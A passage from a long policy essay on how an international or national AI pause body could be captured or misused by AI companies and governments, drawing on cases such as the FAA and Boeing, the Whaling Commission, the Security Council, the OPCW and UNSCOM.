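In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions (ABC News, 2026,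 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Neither ruling covers the export order, which came from a different department and rested on different facts. There are reasons to suspect that it was also retaliation. Sacks had spent months accusing Anthropic of scaremongering, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, raised the alarm, and the security agencies had been worried for weeks. Officials trying to ruin the company would probably not have given up in 18 days, though they might have if they only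 wanted to frighten it. The people involved may also have had different motives.

Outsiders can't tell from the order whether the officials who sent it were vindictive or merely hasty, because nobody had written down beforehand what sort of jailbreak justifies taking a model offline. With such a standard, outsiders could have tested Fable and its rivals against it. The four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard and requested any results. Those results would be better evidence of motive than anything officials have said.

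## How could AI companies capture the body that is meant to stop them?

In June officials acted against a company within a day, but companies usually take longer to influence officials. A permanent pause body would deal with the same few developers for years, giving them time to supply the information it relies on, hire its staff and help write its rules.

### A few with much to gain

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Ordinary people each have too little at stake to prevent this. Quotas on imported oil were then costing Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had strong reason to follow it closely. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). A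 small group can organise more easily, and can then pay for lobbying and election campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office.

Stigler also argued that the oil industry wanted quotas, even though a cash subsidy of half the size would have been worth as much to it, because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938. Would-be truckers applied for more than 5,000 interstate licences a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

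A pause could keep competitors out even more effectively. Suppose developer A leads developer B by six months and earns an extra $1 billion a month while its lead lasts. If the pause body lets B catch up and then stops both, A collects an extra $6 billion. If it freezes both immediately for two years, A keeps its lead for those two years and the six months B then needs to catch up, and collects an extra $30 billion. A could therefore profitably spend up to $240 million, 1% of the $24 billion difference, to make the immediate freeze one percentage point more likely.

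Ordinary safety rules can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms, which can bear the costs more easily (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. Karpf makes a related complaint about Amodei, who wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

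Small firms can also win favorable rules. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A pause body under the same pressure might exempt small developers, and one of them could then do the dangerous work.

### Proof and suspicion

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects, so if an industry gained from a rule, he took that gain to be what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method finds capture far too often. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They would accept a claim of capture only if it showed three things:

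1. what the public interest required, stated in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
3. that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Evidence of a motive can't replace the third. Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."

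Scholars have for decades cited a letter from 1892 as evidence of regulatory capture. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would adopt more of the railways' views as it aged. But this was only a prediction, and the letter can't show what the commission went on to do.

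New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the test for capture exceptionally demanding, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss admit that even their strongest case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, does not clearly pass. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket defining the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. That would work for a pause body if its founding law stated which danger the pause was meant to prevent. The test is good for deciding whether a particular agency has been captured, but lawmakers designing an agency can guard against plausible forms of capture without waiting for proof.

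Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Under what they call weak capture, special interests make regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. They suspect that weak capture is common.

### Jobs after office

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and the industries that deal with it. In the United States, people with federal experience brought in 56% of lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their skill and knowledge. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen tested this claim in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012).

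The economists studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When that member leaves office, the lobbyist keeps their skill and knowledge but loses the connection. This happened to 233 lobbyists in the data, 88 of whom had worked for a senator. In about half the cases, the politician had retired. The economists compared these lobbyists' revenue with that of lobbyists whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, were still in office.

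| Politician who left office | Fall in the lobbyist's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Any senator | 24% |
| Senator on the Finance Committee | 36% |
| Senator on the Appropriations Committee | 31% |
| Representative on the Ways and Means Committee | 35% |
| Member of none of the main budget committees | None detectable |

A typical lobbyist who had worked for a senator lost about $182,000 a year in revenue after the senator left office. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, but it dropped within six months and was still about 20% lower three years later. Skill can't explain that pattern, so clients must have been paying partly for access to someone with power.

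Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that the clients got anything for their money. It also covers congressional staff rather than regulators, and they think former agency staff may depend more on expertise. A former official of a pause body could sell both expertise and connections. AI companies would want somebody who knew how the body judged training runs and could also call the person judging theirs.

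An official who hopes to work for an AI company later has a reason not to offend it now, even if the company has promised nothing. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an outside evaluator who does the same work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one.

Regulators who come from an industry don't always favour it. Tom Wheeler had led the main American lobby groups for cable television and mobile phones before he became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in 2013. Two years later he pushed through net neutrality rules that both groups fought in court.

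### Letting the company check itself

A company knows its models better than any regulator could, so the body controlling a pause would depend on the companies for much of its information. American aviation regulation, which people often propose as a template for regulating AI, has had this problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new airliner, so the law allows it to appoint some of the manufacturer's employees to check the aircraft on its behalf.

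The FAA was supposed to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and examine new or critical ones itself. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That work included the flight controls and their new MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed all 346 people on board.

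*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of what went wrong. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA and had no legal duty to. In 2013 Boeing decided not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because that could bring higher costs, closer examination and more pilot training. A Boeing employee appointed to represent the FAA agreed with the decision, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

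AI companies would have a similar incentive. To avoid Amodei's waiting period, a company could describe its new model as a small update, much as Boeing described MCAS as part of an older system.

The committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture", but not all of its evidence fits the term. Boeing misled the FAA by hiding a test result, which is different from capturing it. The committee's stronger evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on rudder cables for the 737 MAX and lightning protection for the 787. These two decisions come much closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, though neither caused the crashes.

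In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the structure did not give the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work enough independence. This is more worrying than corruption, because it means the delegation could fail even when everyone followed the procedure.

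Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reached a conclusion similar to the House report's about a later stage. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. Their finding helps answer any suspicion that the Democratic staff who wrote the House report wanted to discredit an agency run by a Republican administration.

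### The Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority has a more direct interest in its industry, since it would receive a share of mining proceeds. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. It must decide whether commercial mining may begin, much as a pause body would decide whether training may resume.

In 2022 The New York Times reported that the Authority's staff had given a mining company, now called The Metals Company, data showing where some of the most valuable deposits lay. The data covered areas that the Authority was supposed to reserve for developing countries. The company later gained access to reserved areas through partnerships with small Pacific states. The Authority and the company both denied wrongdoing.

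The following year Germany complained that the Authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, had abandoned his neutral role by opposing proposals that might delay mining. Lodge rejected the accusation. When he sought another term in 2024, the newspaper reported that a diplomat from Kiribati, which had nominated him, had suggested that his rival withdraw in return for a senior post at the Authority. Lodge said he had nothing to do with it. The rival, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, stayed in the race and won by 79 votes to 34.

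These allegations do not prove capture. The convention requires the Authority to organise mining as well as to protect marine life, so an official who favours mining may be doing the job as written. The member states also have not simply done what the industry wanted. In 2021 Nauru, a partner of The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The deadline passed without any rules, and more than 30 countries have called for a pause or a ban.

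The Authority's voting rules are a more serious weakness. When its expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan passes unless two thirds of the voting members of a 36-country council reject it, normally within 60 days. If all 36 vote, a company that has persuaded the commission needs the support of only 13 countries. Under the same rule, a pause body's technical committee could let a company resume training against the wishes of nearly two thirds of the members.

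### Lifting the pause or keeping rivals paused

Carpenter and Moss distinguish "corrosive" capture, in which companies get regulation weakened, from "entry-barrier" capture, in which they use regulation to keep competitors out. They think companies can cooperate more easily on corrosive capture, because every company gains from lighter rules, while a barrier helps some and hurts others. If Carpenter and Moss are right, AI companies would unite more often to lift a pause than to prolong one.

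But the same company may want the pause extended at one time and ended at another. A gains from an extension while its model sells well and B is behind. It gains from ending the pause once B has caught up or A's investors want faster growth. A would do best if it could resume development, perhaps under an exemption for safety research, while B stayed paused.

The public would find a corrupt extension of the pause harder to spot than a corrupt exemption from it, because an extension looks cautious. Journalists who watched only for leniency could miss a decision whose main effect was to protect company A.

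### Do the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the June order, accused Anthropic of stirring up alarm about AI as a strategy for regulatory capture, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that a California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

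That is a good answer about start-ups, but it barely applies to Anthropic's most important rivals, such as OpenAI and Google, which are far above the limit.

Karpf's criticism of Amodei is more generous than Sacks's and harder to answer. Karpf believes Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. He thinks all of Amodei's proposals for pacing would benefit the company, and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered it. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

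In the companies' defence, some have accepted disadvantages. Anthropic introduced its 14-day trial and its delay of at least six weeks in pre-training without waiting for its rivals. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. A company that only wanted to hold others back would have no reason to slow itself down first.

These sacrifices are real but modest, since the 14-day wait probably delays research by much less than 14 days. A company about to sell shares may also benefit from looking responsible. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence that it will give up money for its principles, but the dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than the pace of development.

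The reactions of Anthropic's competitors also count against the simplest version of the charge. If a slowdown mainly protected the leader, the followers should have objected, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Followers might, however, support a slowdown because they expect it to help them catch up. If leading and trailing companies can both have selfish reasons to support the same policy, their support is very weak evidence about their motives.

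If every company has to wait 60 days after finishing a new model, as Amodei suggests, they all stay in the same order and A keeps its six-month lead. A common ceiling of the kind OpenAI's leaders want would let followers catch up while the leader waited. If Anthropic is beating OpenAI, as Karpf says, each proposal roughly suits the company that made it. That doesn't make either proposal wrong. Other researchers can check the evidence behind Anthropic's objections to perplexity as a yardstick, and that evidence would be just as good if Anthropic had nothing to gain.

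A clearer test would be whether a leading company supported a rule that would make it lose its lead, or accepted a judge it could neither choose nor remove. Neither Amodei's essays nor Anthropic's trial has yet put the company in that position. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants AI companies to make decisions that serve the public interest. The case for outside regulation holds even if Amodei is sincere, because he could be wrong about how much delay is enough, and investors could replace him with someone less worried.

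## How could governments capture or misuse it?

A government that wants to influence a pause body can persuade or pay the people who run it, as a company would have to, but it may also vote on the body's decisions, fund it, lend it inspectors and run military programmes that the body never sees. Governments have used all of these advantages on other international bodies, with mixed success.

### Packing the Whaling Commission

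In the 1960s the International Whaling Commission was a club of whaling nations that set quotas so high their fleets sometimes couldn't fill them, according to *Almost Saving Whales* (2012). But any country could join, and as whales became scarce, governments that opposed whaling joined until they outnumbered the whaling nations. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982). The suspension needed three quarters of the votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

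The whaling side then recruited members of its own. Between 1991 and 2006 the International Whaling Commission grew from 40 countries to 70. Both sides had landlocked members. Mongolia and Mali voted with Japan, and Switzerland and Luxembourg voted against it. In 2006 Japan's side won a vote on the Commission's *St. Kitts and Nevis declaration* (2006), which called the moratorium "no longer necessary". It passed by one vote, with one abstention, according to the environmental research institute IISD (2006).

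| Vote | For | Against | Votes needed to change the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982: start the moratorium | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006: declare it unnecessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018: allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The 2006 declaration had no legal force. The Australian Parliament has explained that the ban continues every year unless three quarters vote to lift it, and Japan's side was 16 votes short of that. One Green Planet's *International Whaling Commission rejected Japans proposal resume commercial whaling* describes Japan's last big attempt, which did much worse. In 2019 Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

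Japan may have bought its majority. In 2000 Dominica's agriculture and fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Some conservationists claimed that Japan paid poor countries' membership fees. Togo arrived late at the 2006 meeting with $10,000 in cash. The Irish Times' *Japanese 'vote-buying' could spell a disaster for dwindling whale numbers* acknowledged that nobody had proved where such money came from.

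A Japanese official replied in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002) that Japan gave India, which opposed whaling, 187 times as much aid as it gave St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent got roughly 50 times as much per person. That doesn't prove bribery, because small islands usually get a lot of aid per person.

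A better test is to follow the same country before and after it changes sides. *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel, 2015) did this for developing countries between 1991 and 2006. After a country joined the pro-whaling bloc, Japan's yearly aid to it rose by about $9 per person within a year and $18 within two, and stayed there. Aid from the United States, Britain and France fell by about $19 per person. But that aid was already falling before the country joined, so some governments may have turned to Japan because they were losing other donors. Japanese aid rose only after the country joined, which looks more like a reward. For an island of 100,000 people, $18 each is $1.8 million a year, a small sum for a vote that counts as much as America's.

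The moratorium has outlasted all of this. At the Commission's latest meeting, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution, co-sponsored by Togo and others, that could have led back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day. Whalers killed about 66,000 whales in 1961 and about 2,000 in 2008. The ban accounts for only part of the fall, since there were already far fewer whales left to catch by the 1970s, but it has kept most countries from starting again.

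The Commission lost the ability to change its rules. Between 2007 and 2010, diplomats worked out a compromise that might have cut the yearly kill from about 2,000 whales to under 1,000, in return for making the remaining hunt legal. Campaigners on both sides attacked it, the chairman had to resign, and the deal collapsed. Opponents of whaling chose to keep a ban that some countries ignored rather than accept a legal hunt half the size. Supporters of an AI pause could face the same choice if a looser limit that everyone obeyed would slow AI more than a strict one that the strongest countries evaded.

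### Paying members of the Security Council

The UN Security Council is the closest existing thing to a worldwide pause body, because it can impose sanctions and authorise wars, and its decisions bind every UN member. Five of its 15 members are permanent and can veto its decisions. The other ten serve two years and can't stand again immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this rotation to test whether a temporary seat brings a developing country more foreign aid.

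The two economists compared the aid each country received while on the council with what the same country received in other years, between 1946 and 2001 for American aid and from 1960 for UN aid. In simplified form, they estimated:

ln(aid) = *b* × (1 if on the council, otherwise 0) + country effect + year effect + regional trend

The country effect accounts for some countries always getting more aid than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every country. For American aid, *b* was 0.466. Since e^0.466 is about 1.59, a seat on the council was associated with 59% more American aid. Kuziemko and Werker then sorted the years by how often The New York Times had mentioned the council.

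| Years on the council | American aid | UN aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | up 59% | up 8%, possibly by chance |
| Least in the news | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| Moderately in the news | up 54%, possibly by chance | no detectable change |
| Most in the news | up nearly 170% | up 53% |

Vote buying best explains why aid rose in the year of a country's election to the council, peaked in its second year there, and fell back soon after it left. A seat might instead draw attention to a country's poverty, or a country that was becoming more prominent might win both a seat and more aid, but these explanations fit the timing less well. Countries also campaign for seats years ahead, so they couldn't have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

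The size of the effect is less certain. Kuziemko and Werker treated years without American aid as if the country had received one dollar, which makes any new aid look like an enormous percentage increase. When they left those years out, the increase in the most newsworthy years was about 40%. They estimated the typical gain in such years at $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. Most of the UN increase seems to have come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which Americans had always led.

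They couldn't show that the money changed anyone's vote, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it and most resolutions pass unanimously. A later paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, used voting records from 1960 to 2015. It found that American aid rewarded allies, and argued that Washington sends favours through the International Monetary Fund when American voters would dislike helping a country openly. Governments can also use threats. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

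Buying votes doesn't always work either. In early 2003 the United States reportedly promised temporary members of the UN Security Council large rewards for supporting an invasion of Iraq. It still couldn't get enough support and never put its resolution to a vote, but the council's resistance didn't prevent the invasion.

For AI, the size of the payments relative to the gain matters most. Paying ten members of a pause body $45 million a year each would cost $450 million a year. In the earlier example, freezing two companies at the right moment was worth an extra $24 billion to the leading company. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would gain far more.

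### Removing the director

A government that can't win over the members might remove the person who runs the inspections. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. In 2000 its members unanimously renewed his term early, until May 2005, but he was out of the job by the end of April 2002.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes how Bustani was dismissed. The United States, one of the organisation's largest funders, accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale, and asked him to resign. In March 2002 it proposed a no-confidence motion against him in the executive council, but the motion failed. It then called a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect.

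| Body | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | Failed |
| All member states, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Passed |

Support was about as strong in March as in April, but the council required the votes of two thirds of all its members, while the larger meeting required only two thirds of those who voted yes or no. In April the motion won 87% of those votes, though fewer than half of the countries present supported it. By abstaining, 43 governments avoided both backing the American accusations and offending Washington, but because abstentions weren't counted, the motion had enough votes to remove him.

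Bustani has said he was really dismissed for trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal didn't need to rule on that claim. It found the dismissal unlawful because the decision to remove him cited only a "lack of confidence" in him, and he never had a chance to defend himself before an independent body. The judges wrote that letting member states dismiss a director at will would leave international officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change".

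The judges ruled in July 2003, nearly 15 months after Bustani's dismissal. They awarded him his salary to the end of his term, €50,000 for the injury, and costs. He hadn't asked for his job back, and somebody else had been doing it for a year. The organisation had to pay, not the government that had pushed for his removal, so the ruling did little to discourage that government from trying again.

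The organisation recovered. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, and in 2023 it confirmed the destruction of the last chemical weapons its members had declared. But every later director has known that a powerful member can cut a director's term short. The head of a pause body would know this too, and might hesitate to order an awkward inspection in the country that provided most of the body's funding.

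### Spying through the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM needed surveillance equipment and people to run it, and the United States supplied much of the equipment and many of the people.

From 1993 UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and research sites, eventually more than 300. Inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes until 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence agents who had hidden antennas inside to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders. These messages helped American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders didn't know, though the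 CIA had told their American deputy so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere.

Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on classified documents that he had either seen or heard described. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, thought the story couldn't be true, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed. But the American government stopped repeating its earlier denials when Gellman asked about the new details. His sources said officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and decided it was worth taking.

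The US government did admit to a separate operation, which UNSCOM had requested, to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about weapons and kept the rest to themselves. Press reports said this intelligence helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The same security services guarded the weapons and Saddam Hussein, so even an honest search for weapons would have collected information useful for attacking the regime.

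UNSCOM never returned to Iraq after the bombing. The spying was only part of the reason, since Iraq had blocked inspections in August, five months before the newspaper reports, and the Security Council was already split. Arms Control Today's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* blames Iraq's refusal to cooperate and that split for UNSCOM's end. But the newspaper reports gave UNSCOM's enemies a much better argument. Russia and China wanted its chairman replaced, and France wanted inspectors who weren't on loan from governments, according to RFE/RL. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) found that officials were also worried about other UN disarmament work.

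By then UNSCOM had done most of its job. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from the two inspection agencies, so they were partly judging their own work, but American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The panel also advised the UN to employ its own inspectors wherever possible. A new agency did so, but Iraq kept it out until November 2002, so the country had no UN weapons inspectors for nearly four years.

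A pause body would also need outside help, because most people who can read a frontier company's training code work for such companies or for the governments that watch them. The devices that would intercept data between chips resemble UNSCOM's relay stations, because one country's engineers would probably build them and another country would have to let them in. Each side would want to take the other's devices apart, but Iraq's failure to find the antennas, if Gellman was right, suggests that doing so might not reveal hidden spying equipment.

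### Pausing everyone else

A government that wanted to misuse a pause would gain the most by enforcing it on others while continuing its own frontier AI development. It could do this either openly through an exemption or in secret.

The whaling rules allowed two exemptions. A government that objected to the moratorium in time wasn't bound by it, and any government could issue permits to kill whales for science. Norway objected, and set itself a quota of about 1,300 whales in 2011. Japan said its hunt was for research, and usually killed about 1,000 whales a year. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan redesigned the programme and was hunting in the Antarctic again by the end of 2015.

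A research exemption would be even more useful to a government that wanted to evade an AI pause. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, so almost any treaty would have to let somebody build or keep them. The other obvious exemption is national defence, which outsiders would find harder to check. The US order of June 2026 had a small exemption of this kind. It barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models but let the company's American staff continue using them.

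An agreement can survive open exemptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. It has lasted for more than half a century, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Countries without the weapons accepted the exemption partly because they could see who had them and could look to one of the five for protection.

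Secret exemptions are harder to tolerate. *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper* (Dorsey, 2010) describes how the Whaling Commission struggled with members' violations for its first 25 years. The worst offender was the Soviet Union, which secretly killed well over 100,000 more whales than it reported. The Soviet government also helped to draw up the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a huge secret programme to make them, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors. It survived the revelation, and most countries still belong to it.

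Neither case gave the Soviet Union a lead that its rivals couldn't reverse. Unlike secret whaling, which made the next hunt harder, a secret AI programme could make its own next step easier, because a better model can help build its successor.

Suppose two countries pause at the same level, but one secretly continues. The other discovers this after 12 months and restarts at once. If each step forward takes six months, the cheat is two steps ahead on the day of discovery and still two steps ahead a year later. Now suppose the first step takes six months but each one after that takes 20% less time than the last. The cheat is again two steps ahead on the day of discovery, but a year later it has completed seven steps and the other country two, so the same 12-month lead now amounts to five steps instead of two.

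These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether AI progress would speed up like this for long. If each step became harder, the lead would shrink. A secret programme would also have fewer chips and researchers than an open one, and no customers to pay for it. But its rivals couldn't easily catch up by copying, because distillation requires a model's outputs and a secret model has no public users. It is also unclear what a country could do with a lead of five steps. If it could disable a rival's data centres, the rival might never catch up.

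Inspections could strengthen a secret programme. A small hidden team can't run large experiments without risking discovery. But an inspector inside a rival's company could read the records of large experiments the company had already run, and tell the team which ideas had worked. The team could then skip many of its most conspicuous tests. Spies might steal the same secrets, as AI Frontiers argues, but they would have to get in and avoid being caught, while a treaty would give the inspector authorised access.

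### How far these cases apply to AI

Governments mostly captured or misused these bodies through things the bodies needed. The chemical weapons organisation needed American money, and UNSCOM needed American engineers. The Whaling Commission was able to pass its moratorium because it was open to new members. A pause body could refuse all such help, but it would then struggle to pay its staff or understand what it was inspecting.

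The record may also overstate how well these bodies resist pressure, because it includes only the pressure that somebody exposed. A government that quietly got its way would have left less evidence. It took about three years for newspapers to report UNSCOM's hidden antennas, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, the leading country has at most a year to discover cheating and respond.

The whaling moratorium is the most encouraging case, but it is less encouraging for AI. When the Whaling Commission deadlocked, the commercial quota stayed at zero, which is as strict a limit today as it was in 1986. A compute threshold, however, gets weaker as training methods improve unless someone lowers it. A government that wanted to weaken the pause could therefore do so with less than half the votes, rather than three quarters, because it would only need enough allies to stop the limit from being lowered.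 A rule that lowered the limit automatically would take away much of that advantage.

The effort to end whaling could also succeed even though a few countries refused to stop. The 2,000 whales killed in 2008 were about 3% of the number killed in 1961, few enough for most species to recover. But a pause that stopped 97% of frontier AI development might still fail at its main purpose if the remaining 3% was a well-equipped military programme.

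Buying small countries' votes may matter less for AI. Only a few countries have the chips and companies to build frontier models, and under the MIRI draft the United States and China would at first make the important decisions alone. Neither could outvote the other by recruiting small countries, but each could block any decision it disliked.

Governments also have more to fear from breaking an AI pause than whalers did from breaking theirs. A country that secretly built an AI it couldn't control might be the first to be harmed by it, whereas a country that hunted too many whales mainly harmed an industry that was already declining. But this risk restrains only leaders who believe in it. An intelligence chief who thinks the scientists are exaggerating would see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead.

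## Who should hold the power?

Companies and governments both have reasons to corrupt a pause body, but any arrangement needs them because they own the chips, employ the experts and control the police. The main candidates for the final say in these proposals are the AI companies, a national agency, a coalition of states, and a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people picked by lottery.

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Who could corrupt it |
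| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Hours | The best there is | Weak, since nobody elected them | Investors, or the executives' own interests |
| National agency | Hours, once a law exists | Good, if it can afford the staff | Answers to an elected government, but only in one country | Companies and the president |
| Coalition of states | Years to set up, then as fast as its members agree | Mostly on loan from members | Governments consent, but few of them vote | Its most powerful members |
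| Citizens' assembly | Weeks or months | Depends on who briefs it | Potentially the strongest | Whoever picks the questions and the experts |

### The companies themselves

A developer can stop its own training run within hours, and nobody else understands its models as well. In November 2026, Anthropic chose to postpone pre-training its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

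The delay may do very little for anyone else. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its rivals haven't stopped anything.

Anthropic set the standard, judged that it hadn't met it, and will decide when it has. It could change its mind about any of these, as it has before. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change is defensible, since a lone pause gains little time while rivals continue, but a promise is less reliable when the company that made it can withdraw it. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be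 built safely, but nobody outside the company could hold him to that.

The February decision was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published in November. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some of the signers want AI to advance faster, so the statement is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for a pause.

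Several companies stopping together would achieve more, but an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. A shared limit on model capabilities looks a lot like such an agreement. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that low bids led to dangerous buildings.

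Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. AI companies could likewise agree to go slowly for profit and say they were doing it for safety.

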